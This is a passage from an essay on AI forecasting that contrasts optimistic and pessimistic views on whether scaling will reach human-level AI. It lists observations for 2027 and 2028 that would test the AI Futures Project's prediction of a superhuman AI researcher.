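Optimists argue that forecasters no longer have to guess whether the method will scale, because the growth of language models has answered Minsky and Papert's objection about small problems. Deep learning's products earn money that pays for more computing power, and they now help researchers look for new techniques. If an idea is still missing, the richest companies in the industry would look for it with AI's help, whereas in 1990 that search was left to a few unfashionable researchers with slow machines. On this view, the remaining distance is short enough that misjudging it would make a forecast wrong by years, not decades.

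The pessimistic case is that the gap between resources and results still exists but has moved. In 1988 the press wrongly assumed that hardware comparable to a bee's brain would have a bee's abilities. Forecasters now project that AI will complete year-long software tasks, and readers may conclude that it will do anything a person can do in a year. But the performance trend covers tasks that have a clear specification and a score. If human-level AI depends mainly on work that has neither, extending the trend doesn't show that it will arrive any sooner.

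The optimistic case seems stronger for AI research, where laboratories can measure their own progress and even Tadepalli thinks that AI provides some speed-up. The pessimistic case still has merit for human-level AI, because the step from research to everything else is an assumption. But that objection is weaker than it would have been in 1988, when no network did more than one job. General models already write, translate, program and answer legal questions.

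### Observations to watch for in 2027 and 2028

The forecasts can be tested soon. All of the AI Futures Project's methods predict a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2028. If none exists by the end of that year, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, the forecasts will have failed in much the same way as the DARPA hardware forecast did.

Several earlier signs would favour the optimistic case:

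- A study with similar access at another laboratory finds that AI alone has raised the pace of progress by half or more.
- The length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google grows at least as fast as METR's benchmark trend.
- METR's staff start using tests that AI has designed.
- AI that has become excellent at AI research becomes excellent at medicine, management or household robotics within months, without years of collecting new data first.

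The opposite results would strengthen the pessimistic case. The strongest evidence would be AI that replaces AI researchers but a year later still can't do most other expert work. The case would also be stronger if Claude led most of Anthropic's research but the company's models improved no faster than before October 2025, since that would mean progress was limited by the work humans still did or by the time experiments take. A new technique that suddenly fixed a long-standing weakness would be ambiguous evidence, because it would confirm that an idea had been missing but also show that the wait for such an idea can be short.

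A deliberate slowdown would make all of this harder to interpret, because a forecast date could be missed because of the pause, even if the forecast was right about the technology. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on no such slowdown, so anyone scoring it in 2028 will also need a record of which laboratories slowed down, when, and for how long.
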